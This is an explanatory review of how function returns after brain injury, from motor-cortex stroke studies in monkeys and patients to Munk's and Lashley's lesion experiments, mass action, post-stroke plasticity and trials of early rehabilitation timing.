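# Recovery of Function after Brain Injury: Remapping and Takeover by Surviving Tissue

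## Stroke in the motor cortex and the ways function can return

Recovery of function is the partial or complete return of an ability lost to brain injury. Doctors see it most often after stroke. In the most common kind of stroke, a clot blocks an artery, and some of the tissue beyond it dies from lack of oxygen, forming a region called an infarct. Adults do not regrow this tissue, but over the following weeks and months many patients regain some or most of what they lost, as do rats and monkeys with comparable injuries. Much of what physiologists know about recovery concerns the motor cortex and the hand. An experimenter can use an electrode to find the area of an animal's cortex that controls the hand, destroy a measured piece of it, and count how many food pellets the animal still picks up.

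In *Recovery of Motor Function after Focal Cortical Injury in Primates*, Friel and Nudo (1998) had five adult squirrel monkeys practise retrieving pellets, a task that requires fine finger control, for one to three weeks, until each had settled on one habitual method. They then made an infarct of 2.6 to 3.8 square millimetres in the hand area of primary motor cortex (M1), the cortical strip with the strongest direct control over movement of the opposite side of the body. Forced to use the weakened hand, the monkeys fumbled, bending their fingers more times for each pellet they retrieved. After about a month of practice, they needed fewer finger movements per pellet, and each monkey again used one method in most trials, though for three of the five it was not the method they had used before the injury.

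Some patients follow a similar course. Infarcts in the hand area of M1 make up less than one per cent of ischaemic strokes, so doctors know them largely from single cases and small series. In *Cortical Hand Knob Stroke*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2024) describe a woman of 65 whose left hand suddenly weakened at the office. Her weak grip interfered with the frequent typing her job required. By the fifth month, with regular physiotherapy, she reported nearly complete recovery. *Positive Outcomes of Early Task-Specific Training and Action Observation Mirror Therapy* (Jain, Harjpal and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman of 52 who was much weaker at the start. Her right wrist and fingers had a strength of grade 1 on a five-point scale, little more than a flicker. Two weeks of therapy brought most of those muscles to grade 4.

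The dead tissue did not revive in any of these cases. Which tissue moves the fingers afterwards, and does it move them the same way as before?

### The motor areas and the corticospinal tract

The primary motor cortex (M1) runs along the back edge of the frontal lobe. Nudo, Plautz and Frost (2001) explain in *Role of Adaptive Plasticity in Recovery of Function after Damage to Motor Cortex* that anatomists classically define motor cortex as the region where the least current is needed to make a muscle move. Points for the leg lie nearest the midline, followed by those for the trunk, arm and face. A motor map shows which movement stimulation evokes at each point in the cortex. To draw one, experimenters use intracortical microstimulation (ICMS), passing tiny currents through an electrode in the cortex and noting what moves.

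The orderly progression does not hold within the arm region. Points for the fingers, wrist, elbow and shoulder are intermingled, and the same movement is represented in several separate places. A small infarct can therefore destroy some of the points for a finger and spare others. The size of the hand area also varies by more than 100 per cent between monkeys, according to *Recovery after brain injury* (Nudo, 2013), so two infarcts of equal area may destroy very different shares of it.

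The premotor areas lie next to M1, help plan movement and send their own fibres to the spinal cord. They include the dorsal and ventral premotor cortex on the outer surface of the brain and the supplementary motor area near the midline. Fibres from M1 and the premotor areas travel in the corticospinal tract, which carries commands for skilled movement. The tract contains about a million fibres, 30 to 50 per cent of them from the motor cortex, according to *Linking cortex and contraction*. *The Cortical “Upper Motoneuron” in Health and Disease* cites a count by Dum and Strick in which M1 supplied half of the fibres that start in the frontal lobe, the cingulate motor areas on the inner face of the hemisphere supplied 21 per cent, and the supplementary motor area supplied 19 per cent. An infarct confined to M1 thus spares about half of the frontal lobe's fibres to the spinal cord. However, premotor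 and supplementary motor fibres act less powerfully on the cord than those from M1, as Roux, Savidan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation of the Enhancement Effect of ANCE Treatment on Functional Recovery*.

The corticospinal tract descends through the internal capsule, a band of white matter deep in the hemisphere, to the lower end of the brainstem. *A narrative review of motor control dual pathways* estimates that 75 to 90 per cent of its fibres cross to the other side there, which is why the left hemisphere chiefly moves the right hand. Most of the rest cross lower down and serve the trunk muscles, but some never cross. *Recruitment of ipsilateral and contralateral upper limb muscles following stimulation* reports that in primates, 10 to 13 per cent of the corticospinal fibres from M1 and 23 per cent of those from the supplementary motor area end on the side where they began.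 Both hemispheres therefore keep some access to the weakened hand after a stroke. Researchers call the damaged hemisphere ipsilesional and the undamaged one contralesional.

Two more tools recur in this literature, reversible inactivation and the Fugl-Meyer score. Reversible inactivation means silencing an area for minutes or hours, often with the drug muscimol. In *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, the experimenters injected muscimol into the M1 hand area of two macaques and about half an hour later had them grasp for pellets again while the area was still silent. The Fugl-Meyer score is a clinical measure of motor impairment, and its arm section runs from 0 to 66 (normal). Nudo and colleagues reproduce recovery curves on this scale for 459 patients in the Kansas City Stroke Study. Most of the gain came in the first several weeks, and the level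 a patient reached depended largely on how severe the deficit had been at the start.

### Four sources of improvement

A patient's motor score can rise for different reasons. Tissue that the stroke deprived of blood but did not kill may start working again. Nudo and colleagues describe three other processes: distant tissue recovers from a temporary depression of its activity, surviving tissue takes over the lost function, or the patient reaches the goal with different movements. Each of these four explanations requires different evidence.

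Some of the tissue that stops working in a stroke never dies. The rim around the core of an infarct still gets some blood from neighbouring arteries. Neurons short of blood stop working well before they die, and they start again if the flow returns soon enough. Nudo describes experiments in which Murphy and colleagues watched this through a microscope in living mice. Severe loss of blood flow stripped neurons of their dendritic spines, the small knobs on which they receive most of their inputs, in less than ten minutes. When blood returned within an hour, so did the spines. A pair of scans can identify this kind of rescue if the first shows tissue with too little blood in the first hours and the second shows living tissue in the same place, once again controlling the same movement. Neurons in the rim survive or die within hours or a few days, so a gain that begins in the third week needs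 another explanation. The 65-year-old woman's slurred speech and facial droop had cleared by the time the stroke team reviewed her, and her grip had already risen from grade 3 to grade 4. This is consistent with rescue, but the case report includes no measurement of blood flow in the cortex itself.

The second possibility is recovery from diaschisis, a depression of activity in regions that the injury left intact but that are connected to the damaged area. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term in 1902. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient* recounts that he regarded this recovery as a passive process in which the depression wears off and the function returns. Brain imaging has since confirmed that the depression occurs, and *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* calls it common in acute stroke.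 *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* adds that estimates of its prevalence vary widely because investigators scan at different times and use different thresholds.

To show that lifting diaschisis restored an ability, researchers would want to see a distant, undamaged region go quiet after the injury and then regain its activity in step with behaviour, while doing the same job as before. *Neuron type-specific optogenetic stimulation for differential stroke recovery in chronic capsular infarct* comes close to showing this. The experimenters placed an infarct in the internal capsule of laboratory animals, which spared the cortex above, but PET scans of sugar consumption showed that activity in the sensorimotor cortex had still dropped. They then stimulated selected types of cortical neuron with light for two weeks. In two of the three stimulated groups,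 activity in the depressed zone recovered and correlated with the animals' improvement, though the stimulation might have raised activity and skill separately. Lifting diaschisis also cannot explain recovery that occurs while the depression persists. Nudo and colleagues note that diaschisis can persist after considerable recovery, and *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke* cites work in which the depressed zone of cortex at a late stage was still about 13 times the area of the infarct.

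Surviving tissue may also take on work that it did not do before, or that the animal did not need it to do. This is called vicarious takeover, and researchers can detect it by silencing the suspected substitute in both recovered and intact animals. In *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion* (2013), Hoogewoud and colleagues silenced dorsal premotor cortex in monkeys that had lost the M1 hand area several months before and had regained some use of the hand. The monkeys lost that use again, whether they had recovered unaided or with an antibody treatment. Earlier work had found that intact monkeys keep their dexterity when this area is silenced. The comparison is important because silencing an area that had helped to control the hand all along would produce a deficit in both groups. A change in the motor map is much weaker evidence of takeover,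 since a site that used to move the wrist may come to move the fingers without contributing to the recovered skill.

Finally, the person or animal may compensate by reaching the same goal in a different way. Nudo and colleagues report that patients with moderate or severe arm weakness lean the trunk forward to point at a target, and the woman in the case by Jain and colleagues used her shoulder until her therapists trained her to suppress that movement. Researchers can detect compensation by filming the movement before and after the injury (in patients, usually only after) and analysing its form as well as its success. Measuring success alone can miss it. In *Motor improvements after focal cortical ischemia in adult rats*, rats with an infarct in the forelimb area reached for pellets as successfully as before, but their limb movements had permanently changed.

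These sources are not mutually exclusive. Takeover means that different tissue controls the movement, while compensation means that the limb moves differently, so premotor cortex might take over by driving either the old grip or a new one. The three squirrel monkeys that changed their technique were compensating, but the films alone do not show which part of the brain controlled the new technique. From their motor maps, Friel and Nudo suspected that the relative size of the infarct and its exact position within the hand area determined whether a monkey returned to its old movement.

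Roux and colleagues destroyed the M1 hand area of macaques with ibotenic acid, a toxin that kills neurons without blocking an artery, so the return of blood flow to tissue around the lesion is unlikely to explain the recovery they saw. They counted how many pellets a monkey could take in 30 seconds from a board of narrow slots, using thumb and index finger. Scores first fell to zero, then levelled off in six untreated monkeys at between 38 and 98 per cent of their earlier performance. The animal with the smallest lesion, 14 cubic millimetres, did best, while the one with the largest, 113 cubic millimetres, reached 42 per cent. That overall figure overstates how well its hand recovered, because it regained 59 per cent of its score on vertical slots but only 9 per cent on horizontal ones, where the wrist must turn as well.

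Different movements also recover at different speeds. Aparicio, Ghuman and colleagues (2026), in *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension*, tested two macaques after M1 lesions on a touchscreen task that required only reaching and on another that isolated grasping. Reaching had recovered by day 15 in one animal and day 11 in the other, when both were still abnormally slow to grasp. Three other macaques, which had to reach for a pellet and then grasp it, regained the grasp over weeks and months of rehabilitation. Aparicio and colleagues suggest that long practice shifts control of reaching to circuits below the cortex. If so, those circuits may already have been able to control reaching, but not grasping, when the injury occurred.

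That possibility raises the question of whether the squirrel monkeys ever needed the cortex they lost. Their clumsiness just after the infarct suggests that they did, but a month later they had the skill and still lacked the tissue, which suggests that they could manage without it. Both observations are sound. Whether they conflict depends on which source produced the improvement, and on whether "need" refers to the brain on the day of the injury or after it has had time to adjust.

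## Theories of takeover from Munk to Lashley

Nineteenth-century physiologists met the same conflict as soon as they began to assign functions to parts of the cortex. Their chief method was to remove a piece of cortex and see what the animal could no longer do. If a dog lost the use of a paw, the missing piece had presumably controlled that paw. But many of the dogs recovered. Perhaps the missing piece had never controlled the paw, which would make the method unreliable, or perhaps another piece had taken over, which would mean that parts of the cortex could do one another's work and make it hard to say in what sense each had its own function. Defenders of localisation, the view that different parts of the cortex do different jobs, saw this problem as clearly as their opponents did.

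### Recovery as an argument against localisation

In the 1820s, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and concluded that the cerebrum works as a whole. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions* recounts that his animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and movement and judgement without the cerebrum, but that he found no specific deficit after smaller removals within the cerebrum. His instruments were too crude for precise lesions, which weakens this negative result considerably. He also had a philosophical reason for his conclusion, since according to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* he regarded psychological processes as aspects of a unitary spirit that could not be divided among parts of the brain.

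In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig passed weak currents through the exposed cortex of dogs and found that stimulating particular points moved particular muscles on the opposite side of the body. Friedrich Goltz, a persistent critic of localisation in the following decades, removed large parts of the cortex from dogs and pointed to how much they could still do. He thought most of the early deficit was a temporary disturbance of undamaged parts of the brain, and that only a lasting deficit could show what the removed tissue had done. This idea anticipated von Monakow's diaschisis and allowed Goltz to treat every recovery as evidence against localisation.

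In 1881 Goltz debated localisation with David Ferrier, who had mapped the cortex of monkeys. Goltz relied on a dog that could still move about after extensive cortical removals, and Ferrier on a monkey that a much smaller removal had left paralysed on one side. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, the debate seemed to settle the issue in favour of localisation. The debate left open what recovery meant. More than forty years later, Lashley (1924) wrote in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that physiologists had argued almost continuously about the electrically excitable cortex since Fritsch and Hitzig described it.

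### Munk's dogs

Hermann Munk, a German physiologist, believed in localisation and also took recovery seriously. He operated on dogs, removing a patch of cortex from each occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The dogs could still see well enough to walk round obstacles, but they no longer seemed to recognise what they saw. They walked past their food and did not shrink from a raised whip. Munk called the condition *Seelenblindheit*, psychic blindness, and distinguished it from the lasting blindness he expected after removal of the whole visual area. The biographical article *Hermann Munk* reports that he published his findings in 1878, repeated the work under criticism in 1881, and kept his animals alive for an average of five years, far longer than most of his contemporaries.

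Over some weeks the dogs learned to recognise things again. Munk proposed that the missing patch had held their visual memories, and that the spared visual cortex around it formed new ones as the dogs encountered each object again. This reconciled recovery with localisation, because the tissue that took over was also visual cortex.

The proposal is hard to test. Removing the spared cortex would blind the dog whether or not that cortex had taken on the lost memories, because the dog needed it to see. The facts also fit a different account, in which the whole visual area had always shared in recognition and the remaining part did it badly for a while. Munk also underestimated what an animal can do without a visual cortex. *Roots of blindsight* (2004) reviews later experiments in which monkeys lost all of the primary visual cortex on both sides but kept some vision, including some ability to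 locate things and tell patterns apart.

### Vicarious function, equipotentiality and mass action

Writers on recovery often run together three claims that predict different results.

Vicarious function, an older name for vicarious takeover, means that a specific other brain area takes over the lost function. If so, removing that area should impair that function much more in a recovered animal than in an intact one.

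The American psychologist Karl Lashley coined the term "equipotentiality" for the idea that the parts of an area "are all equally capable of performing the functions of the whole", as *From Action to Cognition* quotes him. If so, two lesions of the same size should do the same harm wherever they lie within the area. The claim is vague unless the size of the area is specified, because the area could be the visual cortex or the entire cortex.

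Mass action means that the deficit grows with the amount of tissue removed from an area, regardless of where in the area it was. Equipotentiality alone does not imply this, since a small remnant might perform the function as well as the complete area did. Under mass action, the remnant still performs the function, but less well.

Equipotentiality and mass action describe how the intact brain is organised, while vicarious function describes a change after injury. The terms are not always used this way. *From Action to Cognition* defines equipotentiality as the capacity of intact cortex to take over any function from an injured region, which makes it a theory of recovery. The distinction matters in experiments because spared tissue that already performed a function before the injury has not taken it over.

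### The habit of choosing the lit alley

Lashley set out to measure these effects in rats. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1926), he trained them in a box with two alleys. A small lamp lit the alley that led to food, and the rat got an electric shock in the dark one. Each rat had ten trials a day, and Lashley counted the habit as learned when it had chosen correctly thirty times in a row. He burned away parts of the rear third of the cortex on both sides, leaving the size and shape of the lesions largely to chance, and later reconstructed each lesion from slices of the brain.

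Forty-nine rats learned the habit before the operation, taking an average of 128 trials and making 42 errors. After a week's rest they made only 1.4 errors, so they had forgotten almost nothing. Lashley then destroyed between 1.5 and 32 per cent of each rat's cortex and tested it again a week later. On average, the rats now needed 45 trials and made 14 errors before they were perfect again. Many rats with small lesions had lost nothing, while some with large ones needed as much practice as they had at first. The correlation between lesion size and number of errors was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the rats ranked in exactly the same order on both.

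The location of a lesion within the rear third of the cortex seemed to make no difference. The seven rats with the worst scores had only one small patch of destroyed cortex in common, near the top of the brain, but seven other rats had lost all of that patch and made no more than two errors each. Twenty-one rats made five errors or fewer, and their lesions together covered nearly the whole region, so a vital spot could not have escaped damage in all of them. Both equipotentiality and mass action therefore held for this habit inside the visual area. They did not extend in any simple way to the rest of the cortex, since lesions of the frontal, parietal or temporal region alone left the habit intact. Two rats did lose the habit when Lashley destroyed almost all the cortex in front of the visual area, and he admitted that he did not know how to interpret these cases.

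Lashley tested two other explanations for the correlation. Diaschisis might have lasted longer after larger lesions, so he gave ten more rats two weeks to recover instead of one. They did no better than fifteen rats with lesions of about the same size that had waited a week. The lesions might also have left blind patches in the rats' vision, but rats too blind to show that they remembered the lit alley should also have been unable to learn it. Lashley had 48 rats learn the task for the first time after the operation. With up to 44 per cent of the cortex gone, they needed 122 trials and made 39 errors, slightly fewer than intact rats, and lesion size hardly correlated with their errors (0.09). One weakness is that Lashley generally knew roughly how large a lesion was while he tested the animal, though he noted five cases in which he had greatly misjudged the size and the behaviour followed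 the true lesion.

The results from the second group of rats are puzzling. An intact rat stores this habit in its visual cortex, or at least needs that cortex to use it, yet a rat with no visual cortex learns the habit just as quickly. Lashley inferred that the intact visual area must somehow restrain the other parts of the brain that could do its work.

### Looking for the substitute

If another part of the cortex takes over a visual habit after the visual area is destroyed, destroying that part should abolish the habit again. Lashley tested this in a 1922 paper on vicarious function after destruction of the visual areas. He used rats that had lost the habit and relearned it, and destroyed further parts of the cortex, choosing different parts in different animals. The habit survived, so no single remaining area had taken over the role of the visual cortex.

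This counts against vicarious function in the strict sense, at least for this habit and for cortical areas removed one at a time. It remains possible that the habit was spread so widely across the rest of the cortex that no single removal could abolish it, or that it came to depend on structures below the cortex. In Lashley's 1926 experiment, one rat's lesion had also damaged the visual parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Lashley cautioned that one animal proves little, but this rat needed 280 trials and made 132 errors, while no rat with damage to the cortex alone needed more than 200 trials or made more than 80 errors.

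Later experimenters disagreed about where the habit goes, or whether it moves at all. *Visual Memory, Brightness and Flux in* cites work by Cloud, Meyer and Meyer from 1982 to support the view that the entire neocortex takes part in such visual habits. It also describes an earlier suggestion by Bauer and Cooper that the memory was never in the cortex. On their account, an intact rat uses its visual cortex to see the two alleys as a pattern. A rat without visual cortex must solve the task in some cruder way, so what looks like relearning may be a change of method, which is closer to compensation than to takeover. Braun, Meyer and Meyer (1966), in *Sparing of a brightness habit in rats following visual decortication*, found that low doses of amphetamine, compared with saline, helped rats re-establish a black-white discrimination after removal of the visual cortex. The title implies that part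 of the old habit survived the operation and the drug made it usable, although a stimulant might simply speed up learning.

Albert Leyton and Charles Sherrington had carried out the same kind of search in the motor cortex before Lashley did. They are best known for stimulating the brains of anaesthetised great apes and recording what moved. Akst's *First Primate Brain Map, circa 1917* reproduces their drawing of a gorilla's left hemisphere. In the stimulation study, Leyton and Sherrington also removed cortex that they had identified as belonging to the arm. The arm was almost useless at first, then recovered much of its skill. When they later removed motor cortex next to the first lesion, the recovered arm did not relapse, although Munk's kind of explanation predicts that it would. The result comes from very few animals, whose recovery they described rather than scored, and it rules out takeover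 only by the cortex they removed. In 1950, Glees and Cole reached the opposite conclusion about neighbouring cortex in monkeys.

Second removals did sometimes bring a deficit back. Kennard and McCulloch, in *Motor Response to Stimulation of Cerebral Cortex*, summarise experiments in which the first operation removed the primary motor and premotor cortex from infant monkeys. These animals were less impaired than monkeys that lost the same cortex later in life. The second operation removed either the frontal cortex in front of the missing areas or the strip behind them, which receives touch from the body. Neither removal causes weakness in a normal monkey, but either one made movement markedly worse in these animals, as vicarious function predicts. The infant brain may be able to reassign work that the adult brain cannot, which could explain the earlier failures. However, the infant monkeys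 had also lost far more of their motor cortex than Leyton and Sherrington's animals, and this larger loss may have forced more distant areas to take over.

### Mazes and the size of the lesion

Mass action became famous through maze experiments. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Lashley reported on rats with lesions in all parts of the cortex, which he had trained in mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* treats the book as the classic case against localised memory. A table in Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* gives the correlations between lesion size and errors in learning as 0.30 for the simplest maze, 0.65 for the next and 0.86 for the hardest. The correlation was weaker, at 0.51, when Lashley tested the memory of rats that had learned the hardest maze before the operation. *Analysis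 and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes such a memory test on 19 rats that had lost between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex. Lashley argued from the results that the functions concerned must be distributed across the whole brain.

Lashley and Wiley repeated the learning experiments a few years later with 127 operated rats and 60 intact ones. Each rat learned one of four mazes, and nearly all then learned the same eight-alley maze, which allows a comparison across the whole group.

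| Cortex destroyed | Average errors in the eight-alley maze |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10 per cent | 53 |
| 10 to 19 per cent | 143 |
| 20 to 29 per cent | 293 |
| 30 to 39 per cent | 449 |
| 40 to 49 per cent | 964 |

Lashley and Wiley fitted the scores with the curve *E* = 38.39*e*^(0.0698*L*), where *E* is the number of errors and *L* the percentage of cortex destroyed. The curve has no threshold below which a lesion is harmless, and errors double with every further 10 per cent of the cortex that a rat loses. Lashley and Wiley did not confirm Lashley's 1929 finding that brain damage made hard mazes disproportionately harder. When they lengthened a maze by adding more blind alleys of the same kind, it became harder for operated and intact rats in about the same ratio.

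Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, objected that none of this required equipotentiality. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own turns. If each sense has its own strictly localised area, a small lesion deprives the rat of some of its cues, and it manages with the others. A large lesion damages several areas and leaves the rat with few cues. Errors will then rise with the size of the lesion, and its exact position will matter little, even though each area has a fixed and separate function.

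Lashley replied that depriving a rat of a sense did much less harm to its maze learning than damaging the cortical area for that sense. He later showed that rats that were already blind lost a maze habit when he destroyed their visual cortex, so that cortex must have been contributing something other than sight. These results rule out the simplest version of Hunter's objection, but they do not show that all areas contribute the same thing. For example, the visual cortex might help with the layout of the maze and the motor cortex with the sequence of turns.

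In the most direct test of whether cortical areas contribute equally, Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose lesions lay mostly within one area and averaged about 16 per cent of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor area averaged 154 errors, compared with 173 for the touch area, 157 for the visual area and only 92 for the auditory area. Lashley and Wiley called the evidence on exact equivalence inconclusive. Individual rats with lesions of similar size could also differ widely. Two rats in the study had each lost about a quarter of the cortex, but after the first trial one made 17 errors in the eight-alley maze and the other made 874. Lashley and Wiley found no explanation in the position or depth of such lesions.

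Large lesions in a rat's cortex also tend to reach the hippocampus, which lies just beneath. In 1926 Lashley noted that damage to one closely tracked damage to the other, but he thought the hippocampus was probably irrelevant. Physiologists now know that rats depend on it to learn their way around, so hippocampal damage is a serious rival explanation for the maze results, though it does not account for all of them. When Lashley and Wiley left out every rat with more than slight damage below the cortex, the average correlation between lesion size and errors fell only from 0.72 to 0.71.

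### What holds up now

Lashley's own data rule out equipotentiality for the cortex as a whole. By the time of his paper with Wiley, he had found that a rat's ability to see patterns depended on a critical area in an all-or-nothing way and had no apparent relation to the total amount of cortex lost. Only a local and partial version of the idea remains possible. The motor map fits this version to some extent, since each finger is represented at scattered points, but the points that survive a small infarct may not be equally good substitutes.

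Mass action holds for some tasks but not others. Lashley and Wiley listed 22 correlations between lesion size and performance from experiments to date. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and three were in between. The correlation was low for learning to open a box by pressing two platforms, once they allowed for clumsiness. Lesion size still helps to predict recovery, as it did in Roux and colleagues' macaques, but a small infarct in the internal capsule can paralyse an arm when a much larger lesion elsewhere would not, because the fibres of the corticospinal tract run close together there.

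The theory of vicarious function has lasted best, partly because the term is now used more broadly. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation to Enhance Upper Limb Motor Practice Poststroke* counts it as a kind of vicariation when spared areas increase their involvement in a function they already served. Such a change is easier to find than a completely new role. Modern second-lesion tests have found areas near the injury on which recovered animals depend, but they do not always show that these areas have taken on a new function. In adult cats that had regained form vision after damage to the visual cortex, physiologists found that neurons in a surviving visual area nearby responded much as they had soon after the injury, so the cats had apparently recovered by using what that area could already do.

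## Spontaneous recovery in the first weeks and months

Munk's dogs came to recognise their food again over some weeks, with no training beyond everyday experience. Researchers call this kind of improvement spontaneous recovery. The term fits laboratory animals better than patients, because nearly all patients receive some therapy and use the weak arm as best they can. In both animals and patients, improvement is fastest soon after the injury and then slows, which suggests that the injury puts the brain into an unusual state for a limited time.

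### The time course

Zeiler, Hubbard and colleagues (2016), in *Paradoxical Motor Recovery From a First Stroke After Induction of a Second*, report that most of the recovery that accompanies training occurs in the first month in rodents and the first three months in people. Rouiller (2026), in *Is there a correlation between functional recovery of manual dexterity*, reports that recovery in 13 macaques with M1 lesions took anywhere from 8 days to about four months to level off.

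The gains can be large. *Enhancing spontaneous recovery after stroke* (Byblow, Shanks and colleagues, 2026) followed patients whose treatment began within two weeks of a stroke. By six months they had gained an average of 23 points on the arm section of the Fugl-Meyer scale and 31 points on the Action Research Arm Test, which grades grasping, gripping, pinching and larger arm movements from 0 to 57 (normal). Most of the improvement came in the first month or so, with smaller gains by three months, according to the University of Auckland's *‘More therapy, earlier’ didn’t boost stroke recovery* (2026). The Fugl-Meyer gains were roughly in proportion to how much each patient had lost, the pattern on which the disputed 70 per cent rule is based.

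These patients had better prospects than most, because Byblow and colleagues enrolled only people whose corticospinal tract still carried signals to the arm. *Critical Period After Stroke Study (CPASS)* (Dromerick, Geed and colleagues, 2021) estimates that two-thirds of stroke patients still lack the arm function they need for usual activities six months after the stroke, when movement typically stops improving.

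### What changes in the surviving tissue

In the first days the infarct takes up water and swells, pressing on the tissue and blood vessels around it. Most of the swelling goes down within a week or two, so its reduction, like the return of blood flow, can explain only early gains.

Meanwhile, surviving neurons switch on genes they used heavily when the brain was first growing. One of these genes makes GAP-43, a protein found in the tips of growing axons. *Efficacy of Rehabilitative Experience Declines with Time after Focal Ischemic Brain Injury*, by Biernaskie, Chernenko and Corbett, cites work in which GAP-43 levels rose around the infarct and in the opposite hemisphere for the first few weeks. Genes for proteins that stop or repel growing axons tend to become active later. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, also grow. Dromerick and colleagues note that in rats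 this branching peaks two to three weeks after the injury, and that the animal's behaviour then influences which new branches survive. Axons sprout over the same weeks, some into distant areas.

Growth that coincides with recovery does not necessarily cause it. Experiments with BDNF, a protein that helps synapses form and strengthen, provide better evidence of a causal link. Zeiler and colleagues cite rodent studies in which raising BDNF in the weeks after a stroke improved recovery and lowering it prevented recovery.

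### Why inhibition can help early and hinder later

The balance between excitation and inhibition shifts as well. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, makes neurons less likely to fire by binding to their receptors. In the first hours after a stroke, injured neurons release large amounts of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, which overexcites neighbouring neurons so much that many of them die too. GABA counteracts this excitation, so blocking it at this stage would probably enlarge the infarct. A few days later this danger has largely passed, and the same inhibition hinders recovery by making it harder for surviving neurons to respond to weak inputs and strengthen them.

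In *Reducing GABAA-mediated inhibition improves forelimb motor function after focal cortical stroke*, Alia, Spalletti and colleagues (2016) tested the later part of this account in mice. They made a small infarct in the forelimb area of the motor cortex and, from day 3 to day 8, gave a daily dose of a drug that weakens GABA's effect. Ten treated mice put a foot through the gaps in a wire grid less often than three untreated ones, both the day after treatment ended and on day 30. In a pellet-reaching task, three treated mice also made fewer errors than three untreated ones by day 30. The drug improved their success without restoring the original movement, as their reaching paths remained longer and less smooth than before the stroke. The groups were very small.

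The same experiments show that a natural fall in inhibition is not enough for recovery. In mice that received no drug, several markers of inhibition around the infarct were still normal on day 7 but had dropped by day 30, while markers of excitatory connections did not change. Yet these mice stumbled on the grid as often at day 30 as they had soon after the stroke. Either the drop came too late to help or inhibition has to fall in particular cells.

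Later work on one type of inhibitory cell favours the second explanation. Parvalbumin interneurons, named after a protein they contain, send brief, precisely timed signals that synchronise neighbouring neurons. Okabe, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Parvalbumin interneurons regulate rehabilitation-induced functional recovery after stroke*, trained mice to make more than 800 reaches a day for three weeks after a stroke. Their reaching returned to normal only if these interneurons were active during training. A drug that made the interneurons work better also improved recovery. Vignozzi, Macchi and colleagues (2025), in *Combining gamma neuromodulation and robotic rehabilitation after a stroke*, found that parvalbumin interneurons became much less active around the infarct. When they combined robot-guided exercise with weak electrical stimulation at 40 cycles per second, a rhythm these cells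 help generate, the mice moved the forelimb better.

Less inhibition is therefore not always better. The results are hard to reconcile completely, because the drug Alia and colleagues used does not appear to spare the synapses of parvalbumin interneurons. The drug may have helped because the mice received it for only six days.

### Evidence for a sensitive period

If the brain is unusually changeable for only a few weeks, the same training should achieve more during those weeks than after them. Biernaskie and colleagues tested this in rats. They caused strokes by injecting a peptide that constricts the middle cerebral artery, which damaged the cortex and the striatum, a movement-related structure beneath it. Groups of seven or eight rats began five weeks of enriched rehabilitation 5, 14 or 30 days after the stroke. They lived in large cages full of objects, four to six rats per cage, and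 could reach for small chocolate sweets with the weak paw for six hours a day, five days a week. Nine other rats with strokes lived in ordinary cages and received the sweets without reaching for them. The table shows how the trained rats compared with these nine after five weeks.

| Test | Started on day 5 | Started on day 14 | Started on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for single pellets | Better | Better | No clear difference |
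| Reaching for pellets on a staircase | Better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Crossing a narrow beam | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Walking along an uneven ladder | Better | Not tested | Better |

The rats that started on day 5 also had more dendritic branches in the motor cortex of the undamaged hemisphere than those that started on day 30.

The ladder result shows that late training had some benefit. Rats that started on day 30 made more errors than the early starters after two weeks of therapy, but had caught up by five weeks. Only five rats per group took this test. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that delayed therapy may have to be longer or more intense to achieve the same result. The late starters had also spent a month with little reason to use the weak paw, so they may have had to overcome a habit of avoiding it as well as a less changeable brain.

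Zeiler and colleagues reasoned that if a stroke opens the sensitive period, a second stroke should reopen it. They taught mice to reach through a slit for a pellet, destroyed part of the forelimb area of M1, and waited a week before retraining them. The mice improved a little in the first four days, then made no further progress in two weeks of training and did not regain their old success rate. Zeiler and colleagues then made a second infarct in the medial premotor area of the same hemisphere and resumed training 48 hours later. The mice were worse at first, but within four days they had passed their previous plateau, and after nine days they were as successful as before the first stroke. Other mice, whose second infarct was in the visual cortex, showed no such improvement.

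The long plateau makes it unlikely that these mice would have improved anyway. The visual-cortex group also shows that the second infarct's location within the hemisphere matters, although this experiment does not establish whether it must lie in the motor system or just close enough to the first. The evidence comes from only 12 mice, all of which resumed training after the second stroke. An untrained group was needed to test whether the mice required the practice. Starting another group's training a week after the second stroke would have tested whether the reopened period closes again.

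There is a human parallel, but only in a single case. In *Spontaneous Paradoxical Improvement of Motor Function after a Second Stroke*, Li, Bloch and colleagues describe a 53-year-old woman whose movement improved after a second stroke in the area of the first.

### Trials of early therapy in patients

Dromerick and colleagues modelled CPASS on the rat experiment. They screened 2,077 patients, enrolled 72, and gave three groups 20 extra hours of arm training on tasks the patients had helped choose. One group started within 30 days of the stroke, another after two to three months, and the third after six months or more. Controls received only the usual therapy.

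A year after the stroke, patients who started at two to three months had gained 6.9 points more than controls on the Action Research Arm Test. Those who started within 30 days had gained 5.3 points more, just short of the 5.7 points that researchers treat as the smallest difference a patient would notice. Those who started after six months had gained 2.4 points more, which could easily be chance. Unlike the rats, the patients did best when they started somewhat later.

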